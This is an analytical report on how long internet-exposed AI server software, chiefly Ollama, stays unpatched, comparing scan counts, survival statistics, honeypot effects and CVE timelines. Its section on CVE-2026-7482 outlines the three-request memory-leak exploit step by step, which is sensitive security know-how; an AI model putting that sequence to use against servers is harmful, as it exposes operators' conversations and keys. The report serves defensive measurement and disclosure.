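# How long exposed AI software stays unpatched: evidence from internet scans

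## What patch lag means and how scans measure it

Patch lag is the time between the first release of a program that fixes a given security flaw (the fix release) and the moment a particular server runs that release. After developers publish the fix, each server's operator decides when to install it, and some take months or never do. Outsiders can observe part of this because many server programs send their version number to anyone who connects. Researchers can collect these version numbers across the internet, count the servers that still run a flawed release, and repeat the count to estimate how fast it falls.

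People who build or run AI systems on their own machines use several kinds of software that such scans can find:

- Model servers, such as Ollama and vLLM, load a language model and answer requests from other programs.
- Experiment trackers, such as MLflow, store the settings, results and saved models of training runs.
- Cluster managers, such as Ray, spread computing jobs over many machines.
- Image and agent builders, such as ComfyUI for images and Langflow, Flowise and n8n for agents and automated workflows, let users assemble a process from blocks in a web browser.

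Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 320,102 publicly reachable services from 15 AI-related tools on 20 April 2025. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of them, ComfyUI for 15,219 and vLLM for 6,077. These counts are based on matches in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and the team checked only a subset by hand.

Most of these services did not need to be public. According to Ollama's documentation, the program listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address only the same machine can reach. To use the model from another computer, an operator changes this setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network interface. Anyone on the internet can then connect unless a firewall blocks them. Hou and colleagues instead describe Ollama as public by default. The packaging probably explains the difference. According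 to *Probllama*, by the security company Wiz, the ordinary Linux installation listens locally, while the version for Docker, which runs software in containers, listens on 0.0.0.0.

An exposed instance is a running copy of a program that anyone on the internet can reach. It may or may not be patched, and it may or may not require a password. Ollama has no built-in login, as Wiz points out, so an operator who wants one has to put another program in front of it. Upgrading Ollama fixes a particular vulnerability but does not stop strangers from using the server's models. An old release behind a login restricts who can use the models but is still unpatched.

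### Four dates

Most studies identify a flaw by its CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws. Four dates matter for each flaw, and they can be far apart: when the fix is released, when the flaw is publicly disclosed, when the CVE is published, and when a given server is upgraded.

CVE-2024-37032 was a flaw in Ollama that let an attacker run commands on the server. Wiz reported it to the developers on 5 May 2024, and they committed a fix to the public code about four hours later. They released the fixed version, 0.1.34, on 8 May. The CVE Program published its entry, *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), on 31 May, and Wiz published its full explanation on 24 June. For an operator who upgraded on 1 July, the patch lag was 54 days counted from the release of the fix, 31 days from the CVE entry and 7 days from Wiz's explanation.

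The gap was longer for a later Ollama flaw. The security company Mondoo dates the release that fixed it, 0.17.1, to 24 February 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) appeared on 4 May, and Cyera, the company that found the flaw, published *Bleeding Llama* (2026) a day later. Mondoo observes that scanners that depend on the public catalogue could not flag the flaw for about two months. The CVE record nevertheless gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public. That date is defensible if a visible code change counts as disclosure, though few operators read code changes.

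| Event | CVE-2024-37032 | CVE-2026-7482 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix release | 8 May 2024 | 24 February 2026 |
| CVE publication | 31 May 2024 | 4 May 2026 |
| Finder's full explanation | 24 June 2024 | 5 May 2026 |
| Upgrade of a given server | Differs by server | Differs by server |

Delays like these are common in open-source software. Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (*Open or Sneaky?*, 2021) studied security releases of packages in seven programming ecosystems and found a median of 25 days between a fix release and the first advisory in either of two large vulnerability databases. Only 61.5% of the security releases they examined had a release note that documented the fix. When a release fixes a flaw without mentioning it (a silent fix), an operator who reads the notes to decide whether an upgrade is urgent will see no reason to hurry.

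The right starting date therefore depends on the question. Counting from the fix release measures how long a server ran a flaw that its operator could have removed. Counting from disclosure or from the CVE is fairer to the operator, who may not have known about the flaw before then. Patch lag as defined above counts from the fix release, but much of the literature does not. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) cites a median of 45 days after disclosure for patching half of a set of vulnerable personal computers. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 34 days, but that is how long developers took to repair source code, whether or not any server was upgraded.

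The upgrade process also depends on the platform. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, and the user only has to restart it. On Linux, someone has to run the installation script again.

### Survival, half-life and the unpatched share

A snapshot is a count of exposed instances and their versions at one date. Write N(t) for the number of instances in a snapshot taken a time t after the fix release, and V(t) for the number of those that run a release with the flaw. The unpatched share is

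p(t) = V(t) / N(t)

It describes the population on that day, newcomers included. To learn what became of the servers that were vulnerable at the start, a researcher has to follow those same servers, which gives a survival curve: the fraction of them that remain vulnerable, plotted against time. The idea comes from medical statistics. If F(t) is the probability that an event has happened by time t, the survival function is

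S(t) = 1 − F(t)

and the event here is that a server stops being a vulnerable exposed instance.

The half-life compresses the decline into one number, the time in which the count of vulnerable servers falls by half. Suppose that in every short interval the same proportion of the remaining vulnerable servers drops out. The count then follows V(t) = V₀·e^(−λt), where V₀ is the number at the start and λ is the constant rate. Setting V(t) to half of V₀ gives a half-life of ln 2 / λ. Two counts taken a time t apart are enough to estimate λ, so with Vt for the later count,

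h = t · ln 2 / ln(V₀ / Vt)

The assumption of a constant rate can fail badly, as it did for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. In the figures Pendleton and colleagues collect, between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, falling to 11% after two days and 3% after sixty. The formula gives a half-life of less than two days over the first two days and about 31 days over the rest of the period, so the result depends on the interval measured. Careful operators patch at once, and the remaining servers belong to people who are slower or absent.

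An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. When the fix is released, all 1,000 exposed servers are vulnerable. A year later, 300 have upgraded, 200 have disappeared from the internet and 500 are unchanged. In the same year, 4,500 new servers have appeared, all running the fixed release.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the original servers are still vulnerable? | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
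| How many of the original servers still online are vulnerable? | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| How many of all servers in the new snapshot are vulnerable? | 500 / 5,300 | 9.4% |

All three are correct. Most of the drop to 9.4% is dilution, a fall in the unpatched share caused by new installations rather than upgrades, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. If no operator had upgraded, 800 of 5,300 servers would be vulnerable, and the share would still have dropped from 100% to 15.1%. Dilution matters most for software that is spreading quickly.

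The 50% figure is also flawed, because it counts the 200 vanished servers as if someone had dealt with them. Some may still be running the old release behind a firewall or at a new address. The half-life of exactly one year has the same flaw, since two-fifths of the decline comes from servers that vanished.

Statisticians call such cases censored: the observer loses sight of the server before knowing how its story ends. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Przymus and colleagues use, keeps each server in the calculation until it drops out of view. At every date tᵢ it takes the number of upgrades dᵢ and the number nᵢ of vulnerable servers still under observation, and multiplies the surviving fractions together:

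Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

In the example, the estimated share still unpatched depends on when the 200 servers vanished. If they all vanished on the first day, 300 of the remaining 800 upgraded, which leaves 62.5% unpatched. If they vanished on the last day, the estimate is 70%, and if servers upgraded and vanished at steady rates throughout the year, it is about 66%. The method assumes that the lost servers would have been upgraded at the same pace as the others, which is doubtful for a forgotten test machine that its owner eventually switches off.

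Few scans allow this kind of calculation. Churn, the appearance and disappearance of servers between scans, makes it hard to follow a machine, because one that changes its address looks like one server leaving and another arriving. New servers can also start out on an old release, so V(t) may include machines that did not exist when the fix came out. Some of the apparent servers may also be honeypots, decoys that imitate a real program to attract attackers.

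### From a version number to a verdict

Scanners read the version banner, the number a server reports about itself, and compare it with the range of affected versions in an advisory. They seldom test whether the flaw can be exploited. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which takes a list of services from FOFA, extracts each version from an address such as /api/version or from data embedded in a web page, and matches it against the advisories. The comparison treats each part of the version as a whole number, so 0.1.9 is older than 0.1.34.

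The security company Tenable sells a scanner with a check of this sort for CVE-2024-37032 and a related flaw. The check, described in *Ollama &lt; 0.1.34 Multiples Vulnerabilities* (2025), treats any Ollama server whose response header gives a version below 0.1.34 as affected and rates the severity "critical". Tenable says its scanner "has not tested for these issues" and relies only on the self-reported version number.

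The version number a server shows is often enough to measure patch lag, because patch lag concerns which release the server runs. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could get in. The record for CVE-2026-7482 recommends that operators who cannot upgrade require a login for the two functions the attack needs. A server protected this way may still show its old version number to a scanner and be correctly counted as unpatched, even though this route from the internet is closed.

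Backports can make a patched server look unpatched. A backport is a fix that a supplier adds to an old release without changing the main version number, as enterprise Linux distributions often do. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, tells users that it cannot detect these fixes, and it labels any vulnerability matched by version alone as unverified. A server can also report a false version in its banner, and honeypots, which are decoys for attackers, have a reason to do so.

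Incomplete or incorrect advisories can also make scans less accurate. The official record for CVE-2024-37032 has "n/a" in the product and version fields. Its description gives the affected versions as "before 0.1.34", but a program that relies on the structured fields has nothing to match. The change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2024-37032* shows that the standard product entry for Ollama was added only on 1 May 2025, almost a year after the fix. For the 2026 flaw, AhnLab's *Ollama Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7482)* lists 0.17.1 "and earlier" as affected, although 0.17.1 is the release that fixes it. A scan that used this range would count an operator who had installed the fix as unpatched.

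Errors at the old end of the affected range are more common and usually less damaging. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, traced flaws in C and C++ programs back to the code changes that created them. In their sample, 85% of records in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) began the affected range too early. They suggest that analysts, who usually know only the fixed version, tend to mark everything before it as vulnerable. The count of vulnerable servers then includes some that are too old to have the flaw. In the other direction, *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024) cites earlier research in which the database omitted affected versions altogether for some particularly critical flaws.

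*Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) tested the accuracy of version matching for 20 CVEs that Shodan assigns from banners. The researchers sent the listed servers harmless requests designed to reveal whether each flaw was present, and more than 95% of Shodan's matches failed the test. They do not claim that these 20 CVEs represent the thousands Shodan tracks this way, and the result does not carry over directly to patch lag. Their test detects only flaws that respond from outside, so a server running a flawed release with the dangerous function switched off counts as a false positive in their study but as unpatched in a version count. Direct tests also miss some vulnerable servers. When the team set up its own servers, with ten flaws in known states, its scanner raised no false alarms but found only 79% of the vulnerable ones.

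## One Ollama flaw in scans from 2024 to 2026

CVE-2024-37032, which Wiz nicknamed Probllama, lets anyone who can reach an unpatched Ollama server write files to it and, in the usual Docker installation, take control of it. The fix, version 0.1.34, came out in May 2024. Several groups have since scanned the internet for old Ollama releases, so the flaw looks like a good test of how quickly operators upgrade.

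Four of these groups published figures. Wiz scanned in June 2024, about a month after the fix. Oligo, a security company, published *More Models, More ProbLLMs* that October, when it announced flaws it had found in Ollama. *Vulnerable Ollama instances* (Acherir and Frederic, 2025), written for the security company FuzzingLabs, reported on a sample. The most recent figure is from February 2026, in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed servers.

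| Date | Scanner | Sample | Releases counted as vulnerable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Wiz | Over 1,000 exposed instances | Below 0.1.34 | "A large number", no count |
| October 2024 | Oligo | About 10,000 IP addresses | Not stated, probably below 0.1.46 or 0.1.47 | 1 in 4 |
| July 2025 | Acherir and Frederic | 1,000 instances | Below 0.1.47 | 26 (2.6%) |
| July 2025 | Acherir and Frederic | The same 1,000 | 0.3.14 and below | 74 (7.4%) |
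| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 instances without a login | Below 0.1.34 | Roughly 1,000 (about 8%) |

Only Wiz and LeakIX looked for Probllama itself. Wiz did not publish a count of vulnerable servers, so LeakIX's 8% is the only figure from the four scans for the share of servers not patched against this flaw.

### What each group counted

Wiz reported that its scan found over 1,000 exposed instances and, separately, that a large number of exposed instances were running a vulnerable version as of 10 June. News reports often merge these statements and credit Wiz with finding over 1,000 vulnerable servers. OECD's *Critical RCE Flaw in Ollama AI Platform*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary stating that over 1,000 exposed instances "remain unpatched". It also lists a TechNadu headline about "1,000 Vulnerable Instances".

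The merged figure may be close to correct. On 10 June the fix was 33 days old and Wiz had not yet published its explanation, so most operators had little reason to know about the flaw. But if the scan found only slightly more than 1,000 instances in total, 1,000 is close to the maximum number that could have been vulnerable.

Oligo asked each public server for its version and got answers from around 10,000 IP addresses. One in four, or roughly 2,500, was vulnerable to the flaws Oligo had found. It is unclear which version Oligo used as the cutoff, because it reported six flaws with different fix releases. By its own list, 0.1.34 fixed one and 0.1.46 fixed two, while another was still present in 0.3.14, the newest release it mentions. Yet in its summary, Oligo gives 0.1.47 as the fix for all four flaws that received CVE numbers. If Oligo had counted the unfixed flaw, nearly every server would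 have been vulnerable, so the cutoff was probably 0.1.46 or 0.1.47. Servers below 0.1.34 are a subset of that group, so at most a quarter of Oligo's servers were still open to Probllama in the autumn of 2024.

The FuzzingLabs sample gives a much lower maximum for the share of servers vulnerable to Probllama. Acherir and Frederic found 26 of 1,000 instances below 0.1.47, the version that fixed a later flaw, CVE-2024-7773. Those 26 include any servers vulnerable to Probllama. They do not explain how they chose the 1,000. If they chose them at random, the true share of instances below 0.1.47 would be between about 2% and 4%, allowing for sampling error.

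Their estimate for the whole internet contains an arithmetic error. They report that the search engine Shodan listed 270,988 Ollama instances, and that two competitors, Censys and ZoomEye, listed about 200,000. For the 74 servers with the second flaw, they extrapolate to 14,800, which is correct for a population of 200,000. For the 26, they give about 4,000, but the same population yields 5,200:

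0.026 × 200,000 = 5,200

A total of 4,000 would require a population of about 154,000, a number that does not appear in their post. With Shodan's count, the total would be about 7,000.

LeakIX scans continuously and counts only instances that anyone can use without logging in. It found 12,269, of which roughly 1,000 reported a release vulnerable to Probllama, some 21 months after the fix. The other 11,000 or so had the fix but were still open to anyone. Servers with the fix can also be out of date. In a 2025 sample in Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet*, the most common release was 0.5.7, and only about 7% of servers ran the latest one.

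### Do the counts form a curve?

The figures for Probllama are at most 25% in October 2024, at most 2.6% in July 2025, and about 8% in February 2026. The first two could be part of a normal decline, but the third can't be if all three describe the same population.

Write p₃₄ for the share of servers below 0.1.34 and p₄₇ for the share below 0.1.47. If operators only ever upgrade, then

p₃₄(February 2026) ≤ p₄₇(February 2026) ≤ p₄₇(July 2025)

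The first inequality always holds, because every server below 0.1.34 is also below 0.1.47. The second holds because upgrades can only shrink the group of old servers, and new installations of current releases lower that group's share further. But with the published figures, the left side is about 8% and the right side is 2.6%.

The share of servers on old releases could have risen for reasons other than upgrading. If patched servers going offline were the only cause, then in a group of 1,000 servers with 26 old ones, about 70% of the patched servers would have had to disappear in seven months while every old one stayed. If new servers were the only cause, about 60 would have had to appear on releases more than a year out of date for every 1,000 existing servers, with none on current releases. Some of both surely happened, since anyone can still install an old version, but neither seems likely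 on the scale required. A difference between the two samples is a simpler explanation.

The absolute numbers give another result, which depends on which scans are compared. The corrected FuzzingLabs estimate is 5,200 servers below 0.1.47, and LeakIX found about 1,000 below 0.1.34, which is compatible with a steep fall. Ignoring the different thresholds, these two numbers give a half-life of about three months. Going from Oligo's 2,500 to LeakIX's 1,000 gives about a year. Between Oligo and FuzzingLabs the number of old servers doubles, so there is no half-life. These results have no value as estimates of patch lag, since someone could easily get almost any answer by choosing which two of the four scans to compare.

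### The apparently constant thousand

The press version of the Wiz figure and the LeakIX figure from 20 months later are both about 1,000. The first number was not a count of vulnerable servers, so the similarity doesn't show that nobody upgraded in between.

Even if it had been, an unchanged total could have several explanations. The same 1,000 machines might have stayed online without being updated, or most of them might have been gone by 2026 and replaced by others set up from an old copy of the software. The scans might also have differed in reach. Wiz found just over 1,000 exposed instances in June 2024. Less than five months later, Oligo found about 10,000. Ollama was spreading quickly, but a tenfold increase in that time suggests that Wiz's scan missed many servers. If the scan found only a tenth of those online, and most of them were vulnerable, the real number of vulnerable servers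 in June 2024 was closer to 10,000. LeakIX's 1,000 would then mean a drop of about 90%.

The LeakIX count alone shows only that, in February 2026, about 1,000 open servers reported a release that had been obsolete for 21 months, although the upgrade was free. Servers online since before the fix had gone all that time without it, and the rest had started out on a release with a known critical flaw.

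Some of the 1,000 may be honeypots, decoys set up to record attacks. LeakIX notes that Metasploit, a widely used security-testing toolkit, includes a module for Probllama. Anyone running an Ollama honeypot therefore has a good reason to make it report an old version.

### Decoys in the count

Honeypots can greatly inflate counts of exposed Ollama hosts. Censys scans the whole internet and sells access to the results. Its *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a one-day snapshot from September 2025 with Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts appeared to run at least 49 different services each, whereas no host at Hetzner, the next-largest provider, ran more than 26. A real model server has little use for dozens of unrelated services, but they would help a decoy attract every kind of attacker. Censys removed all hosts with more than 45 services,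 which left about 10,600.

The rule is crude because it keeps decoys that imitate only Ollama and excludes real machines that run many services. Censys also sent two harmless questions to the models on the remaining 10,600 hosts, and only about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. Those that didn't answer may still be real, since a request can time out or a server may have no working model. Still, the number of hosts that look like Ollama can be several times the number that demonstrably run a model for strangers.

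None of the four groups that counted versions describes a comparable filter. The effect of decoys on the unpatched share depends on which versions they report. Suppose half of the FuzzingLabs sample, about the proportion that Censys removed, were decoys reporting recent versions. The 26 old servers would then make up 5.2% of the 500 real ones, rather than 2.6% of the full sample, which closes about half the gap to LeakIX's 8%. If the decoys instead reported old versions, the real share would be lower than 2.6% and the gap would widen.

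### Servers that come and go

A second explanation is that most exposed Ollama servers are online only briefly. In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days. About 63,000 of these (36%) appeared exactly once. Another 13%, the roughly 23,000 hosts that SentinelLABS calls the persistent core, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

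The total number of hosts depends heavily on how long the scanning lasts. The 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day, close to the 21,100 hosts in Censys's one-day snapshot. Counting hosts over the whole period gives seven times the daily average. Some of the extra hosts are probably the same machines at new addresses. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers, where addresses often change.

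The length of the collection period can affect the unpatched share as well as the total number of servers found. A one-day scan mostly finds servers that are always on. In a list collected over many months, a test machine that was online for an afternoon counts as much as a server that ran all year. If the two kinds of machine run software of different ages, the two methods produce different unpatched shares from the same population.

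An invented example shows that the difference can be as large as the one between FuzzingLabs and LeakIX. Suppose 10% of the persistent hosts and 1.5% of all other hosts run an old release. Counting each host once gives

0.13 × 10% + 0.87 × 1.5% ≈ 2.6%

while counting each observation, as an average one-day scan in effect does, gives

0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 1.5% ≈ 8.0%

Nobody has shown that this happened. SentinelLABS did not publish version numbers, and it is unclear when FuzzingLabs collected its sample. Machines left running for two years plausibly have older software than machines set up last week. But the persistent core also includes servers that people depend on and may maintain carefully, which would have the opposite effect.

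### Search engines that disagree with themselves

Three of the counts come from the search engine Shodan. It listed 270,988 Ollama instances in July 2025, according to Acherir and Frederic. Two months later, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* also used Shodan to study Ollama. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), a post in the newsletter Insecure Stack, gives Cisco's result as 1,139 and reports over 25,000 for the same query in April 2026.

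The newsletter's author thinks that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but that this improvement cannot explain a 22-fold increase, and concludes that exposure is growing at a worrying rate. The July 2025 figure makes that conclusion hard to accept, because if these totals tracked real servers, more than 99% of them would have disappeared between July and September 2025, before the number rose again. Changes in how Shodan identifies the software, or differences in the queries, are much more likely to explain the swings.

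Censys counts show a similar discrepancy. Acherir and Frederic cite Censys for about 200,000 instances in July 2025, almost ten times the 21,100 hosts that Censys itself reported in September. Censys left out servers that it lists by domain name, which may explain part of the gap. This discrepancy makes extrapolations such as FuzzingLabs's 14,800 uncertain. The same 7.4% would be about 1,560 servers on Censys's own unfiltered host count and fewer than 800 on the filtered count.

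Even the figures for one country vary. LeakIX found 1,364 exposed instances in Germany in February 2026, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives 3,550 for April. The security company Rapid7 found 1,306 in November, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

Rapid7's scan on 10 November 2026, the latest of these counts, found 7,675 open Ollama servers worldwide. It did not establish which versions they ran, so it cannot update LeakIX's 8%. It found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the servers, or 54.8%. On 55 servers, the list of installed models contained entries with encoded paths to password files and other sensitive data. Cornelißen notes that the method resembles Probllama and that the entries do not prove that anyone obtained the files. They are evidence of attempts, which an attacker can also make against a patched server. Some of the other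 traces dated from June and were still in the model lists in November. An operator who has not noticed a stranger's entry for five months is probably not following security releases either.

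## Ollama's version mix and a fix released without a security notice

The scans for CVE-2024-37032 only separated servers running versions below 0.1.34 from the rest. A full breakdown by version can also suggest when someone last installed or upgraded each server. In 2025 Malware Patrol, which sells data on online threats, found over 14,000 exposed Ollama servers and published a partial breakdown for a sample of 4,400. Five releases accounted for 44.7% of the sample, and four were at least twelve weeks old.

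### The age of the sampled releases

Malware Patrol gives no date for its scan but reports that about 7% of the servers ran the latest stable release. That release was almost certainly 0.9.0, the newest in the published list, which had a 7.0% share. pkg.go.dev's *api* (2025), a page in the public index of Go software, dates 0.9.0 to 29 May 2025, and pkg.go.dev's *ollama* (2025) dates 0.9.4 to 30 June. Other releases came out between those two, so the scan most likely took place in the first weeks of June.

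For the older releases, only a latest possible release date is available. Arch Linux's package page, *ollama 0.5.12-2* (2025), shows that the distribution built its package of 0.5.12 on 2 March 2025, so that version and all earlier ones were out by then. The ages below are therefore minimums for the 0.5 releases.

| Release | Share of sample | Servers (approx.) | Release date | Age at the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
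| 0.5.7 | 13% | 572 | By 2 March 2025 | At least 88 days |
| 0.5.10 | 11.5% | 506 | By 2 March 2025 | At least 88 days |
| 0.5.11 | 7.4% | 326 | By 2 March 2025 | At least 88 days |
| 0.5.12 | 5.8% | 255 | By 2 March 2025 | At least 88 days |
| 0.9.0 | 7.0% | 308 | 29 May 2025 | At most 32 days |

The four 0.5 releases make up 37.7% of the sample, or about 1,660 servers. Malware Patrol says 0.6.2, 0.6.5, 0.6.8 and 0.7.0 were also common but gives no shares for them, so nobody can calculate a median age.

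The 7% share on the latest release is less worrying than it sounds, because Ollama's developers release new versions often. They published 0.7.0 on 14 May, 0.7.1 on 23 May (according to pkg.go.dev) and 0.9.0 on 29 May, so an operator who upgraded on 22 May was at least two releases behind a week later. The pace was similar in 2026. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists five finished releases between 29 October and 21 November. At this pace, the share of servers on the latest release depends heavily on how many days ago it came out, so the share on releases several months old is a better sign of neglect.

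An old release isn't necessarily vulnerable. Malware Patrol lists five catalogued flaws in Ollama to show why upgrades matter, but according to that list, all five had been fixed by version 0.3.13, and every version it names in the sample is newer than that. However, pkg.go.dev lists six known flaws in 0.7.0, which was released only 15 days before 0.9.0. Most of them could be used to crash the server.

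### Do servers keep the release they started with?

Perhaps most people install Ollama once and never upgrade it. The version mix would then reflect when people set up their servers, with peaks at the versions that were current when many of them did so.

Early 2025 is the obvious candidate for such a peak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model, on 20 January, and many people wanted to run it on their own machines. Six weeks later, all four 0.5 releases in the table were out. Malware Patrol found the smallest version of R1 on 38.1% of the sampled servers and reported a combined 33% for four larger versions. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 38% and 71% of the servers had some version of R1.

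That fits, but it is weak evidence. Malware Patrol reports versions and models separately, so we can't tell whether R1 was more common on servers running 0.5.7 than on those running 0.9.0. Strangers can also add models to an open server, so the owner may not have installed R1. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that the model list Ollama gives to any visitor includes a date for each model, which would allow a better test. If the oldest models on the 0.5.7 servers mostly dated from January and February 2025, the case for a DeepSeek peak would be much stronger.

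A peak can also occur without a rush. If the same number of people install Ollama every day and none of them upgrade, a release that stays current for 30 days ends up on ten times as many servers as one that the developers replace after three. To find a rush, a researcher would have to divide each release's share by the number of days it was the newest, which requires exact release dates for the whole 0.5 series.

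Taken strictly, the idea that servers never upgrade can't be right unless a great many of them also disappear. Oligo's scan in October 2024 reached about 10,000 servers, and none of them can have been running 0.5.7, which did not exist yet. If all of them had stayed online unchanged, they would have made up about 71% of Malware Patrol's 14,000:

10,000 / 14,000 ≈ 71%

The five releases in the table are all 0.5.7 or later and account for 44.7% of the sample, so at most 55.3% of servers ran anything older. The FuzzingLabs sample from July 2025 suggests a much lower figure, with only 7.4% of servers on 0.3.14 or below. The scans differ in reach, so these percentages are rough, but most of the 2024 servers had evidently either upgraded or gone offline. More may well have gone offline than upgraded, given how many exposed servers come and go.

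The idea fits better in a looser form, in which a server stays on the release that was current when someone last had a reason to work on it. For Ollama, that reason is often a new model. The release notes, which Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* reproduces at length, are mostly about new models and features. An owner who upgraded in February 2025 to try R1 and then lost interest would leave the server on a 0.5 release, whether it was first set up that month or the year before.

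A single scan can't show how long a server has gone without an upgrade. A server running 0.5.7 in June 2025 may have started on that release in January, or it may be older and last upgraded that winter. Someone may also have set it up in May from an outdated template, in which case it had been exposed for only a few weeks. Some servers may be decoys that always report the same version. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to scan the same addresses again and record which version numbers changed, but Malware Patrol has published only one breakdown.

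### A fix that nobody announced

Ollama fixed CVE-2026-7482, or Bleeding Llama, in February 2026, but operators did not hear about the flaw until May. A security warning about it therefore could not have prompted anyone to upgrade before then.

The flaw was in the code that converts models from one number format to another. A model file begins with a description of its contents, including how many numbers each block of data holds. Ollama did not check that description against the actual data. In Cyera's demonstration, an attacker uploads a small file whose description lists a million numbers and requests that the server build a model from it. The server reads past the end of the file's data into whatever else is in its memory, and saves the result as part of the new model. The attacker chooses a conversion that loses no information, from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, so that the stolen data remains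 readable. A final request makes Ollama upload the finished model to the attacker's machine.

The attack takes three requests and no password. The memory can contain other users' conversations, the hidden instructions given to models, and environment variables, where many programs keep their access keys.

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and sent a reminder on 13 February. By its account, Ollama replied on 25 February with a proposed fix and asked the researcher to apply for a CVE number. The next day the researcher suggested that Ollama publish a security advisory on GitHub, because this would be faster than applying to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. The researcher also warned that users would not know the upgrade was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix.

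Ollama released the fix as version 0.17.1 on 24 February, or on 25 February according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. The release notes list six changes:

- support for Nvidia's Nemotron models
- lower memory use in the engine for Apple computers
- web search in the desktop app
- improvements for two other model families
- a different default for converting models on the Apple engine
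- a setting that turns off automatic update downloads

None of them mentions a security problem. The fifth concerns the same kind of operation as the flaw, but an operator would have had no reason to infer a security problem from it.

The CVE number took another two months. The researcher applied to MITRE on 2 March, asked again on 26 March, and on 26 April turned to Echo, another organisation that can issue CVE numbers, which assigned one two days later. Cyera's timeline dates the CVE's publication to 1 May, three days earlier than the CVE Program's record, and Cyera's technical report to 2 May, three days earlier than Cyera's own advisory. The timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that doesn't exist, so the CVE Program's record is the safer source where the two disagree.

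The next table applies three starting dates to a server that its owner upgraded on 8 May and to one that was still unpatched on 10 November.

| Counting from | Upgraded on 8 May 2026 | Still unpatched on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix release, 24 February | 73 days | 259 days |
| CVE record, 4 May | 4 days | 190 days |
| Cyera's advisory, 5 May | 3 days | 189 days |

The first owner acted within days of learning about the flaw but has a patch lag of 73 days, 69 of which passed before the CVE record appeared. The choice of starting date makes little difference to the second owner's patch lag.

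During those 69 days, vulnerability scanners and programs that suggest updates had no catalogue entry to match. One such program, Renovate, checks software projects for outdated components. Renovate's *fix(deps)* (2026) is a request, marked as a security update, to move one project from Ollama 0.3.6 to 0.17.1. Renovate opened it on 8 May, four days after the CVE record appeared, and copied its explanation from GitHub's advisory database. The fix had been available since February, but without a catalogue entry Renovate could not identify it as a security fix.

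Even organisations that take care over security can miss an unlabelled fix. An update request for Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's collection of vetted software packages, moves Ollama directly from 0.12.11 to 0.24.0. The package had therefore stayed on a vulnerable release while Ollama published 0.17.1 and 29 further releases. Iron Bank's entry is a package definition, not a server on the internet, but anyone who installed from it in that period got the flaw.

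Developers sometimes don't announce a security fix, to avoid alerting attackers to the flaw before users upgrade. It is unknown whether this was Ollama's reason, and it did ask for a CVE number. The argument is weak for open-source software anyway. The code change was public from February under the title "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", from which a skilled reader could tell roughly what was wrong. Attackers who study code changes could have known about the flaw more than two months before operators did.

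There is no sign that they used it in that time. On 4 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the CVE record that listed exploitation as "none". That is limited reassurance, because the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in the server's logs, according to Indusface.

Many servers will have received the fix anyway, since anyone who upgraded in March to run a new model got it without knowing. From February to May, before the warning, routine upgrades should have slowly reduced the number of vulnerable servers. If the warning made a difference, the number should then have fallen faster. Checking this would require version numbers recorded every week from February on, and no such series seems to exist.

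### 300,000 exposed servers, not 300,000 vulnerable ones

Cyera's advisory puts the number of exposed servers at about 300,000. It does not explain where the number comes from or how many of those servers ran a release below 0.17.1. Cyera's technical report also describes the flaw as "potentially impacting 300,000 servers globally".

Others repeated the figure with less caution. The Hacker News wrote in *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers globally". SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* opens by saying that roughly 300,000 deployments are prone to information theft. On 7 May, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, put the number at risk at more than 300,000 in *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

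This is a count of vulnerable servers only if every exposed server was still running a version older than 0.17.1 ten weeks after that release, including the servers set up in March and April. Nobody has shown this, and it is very unlikely for software with several new releases a month.

Even as a count of exposed servers, 300,000 is far higher than most other counts, including the roughly 25,000 that Shodan listed in April 2026. Only Shodan's doubtful July 2025 total of 270,988 comes close.

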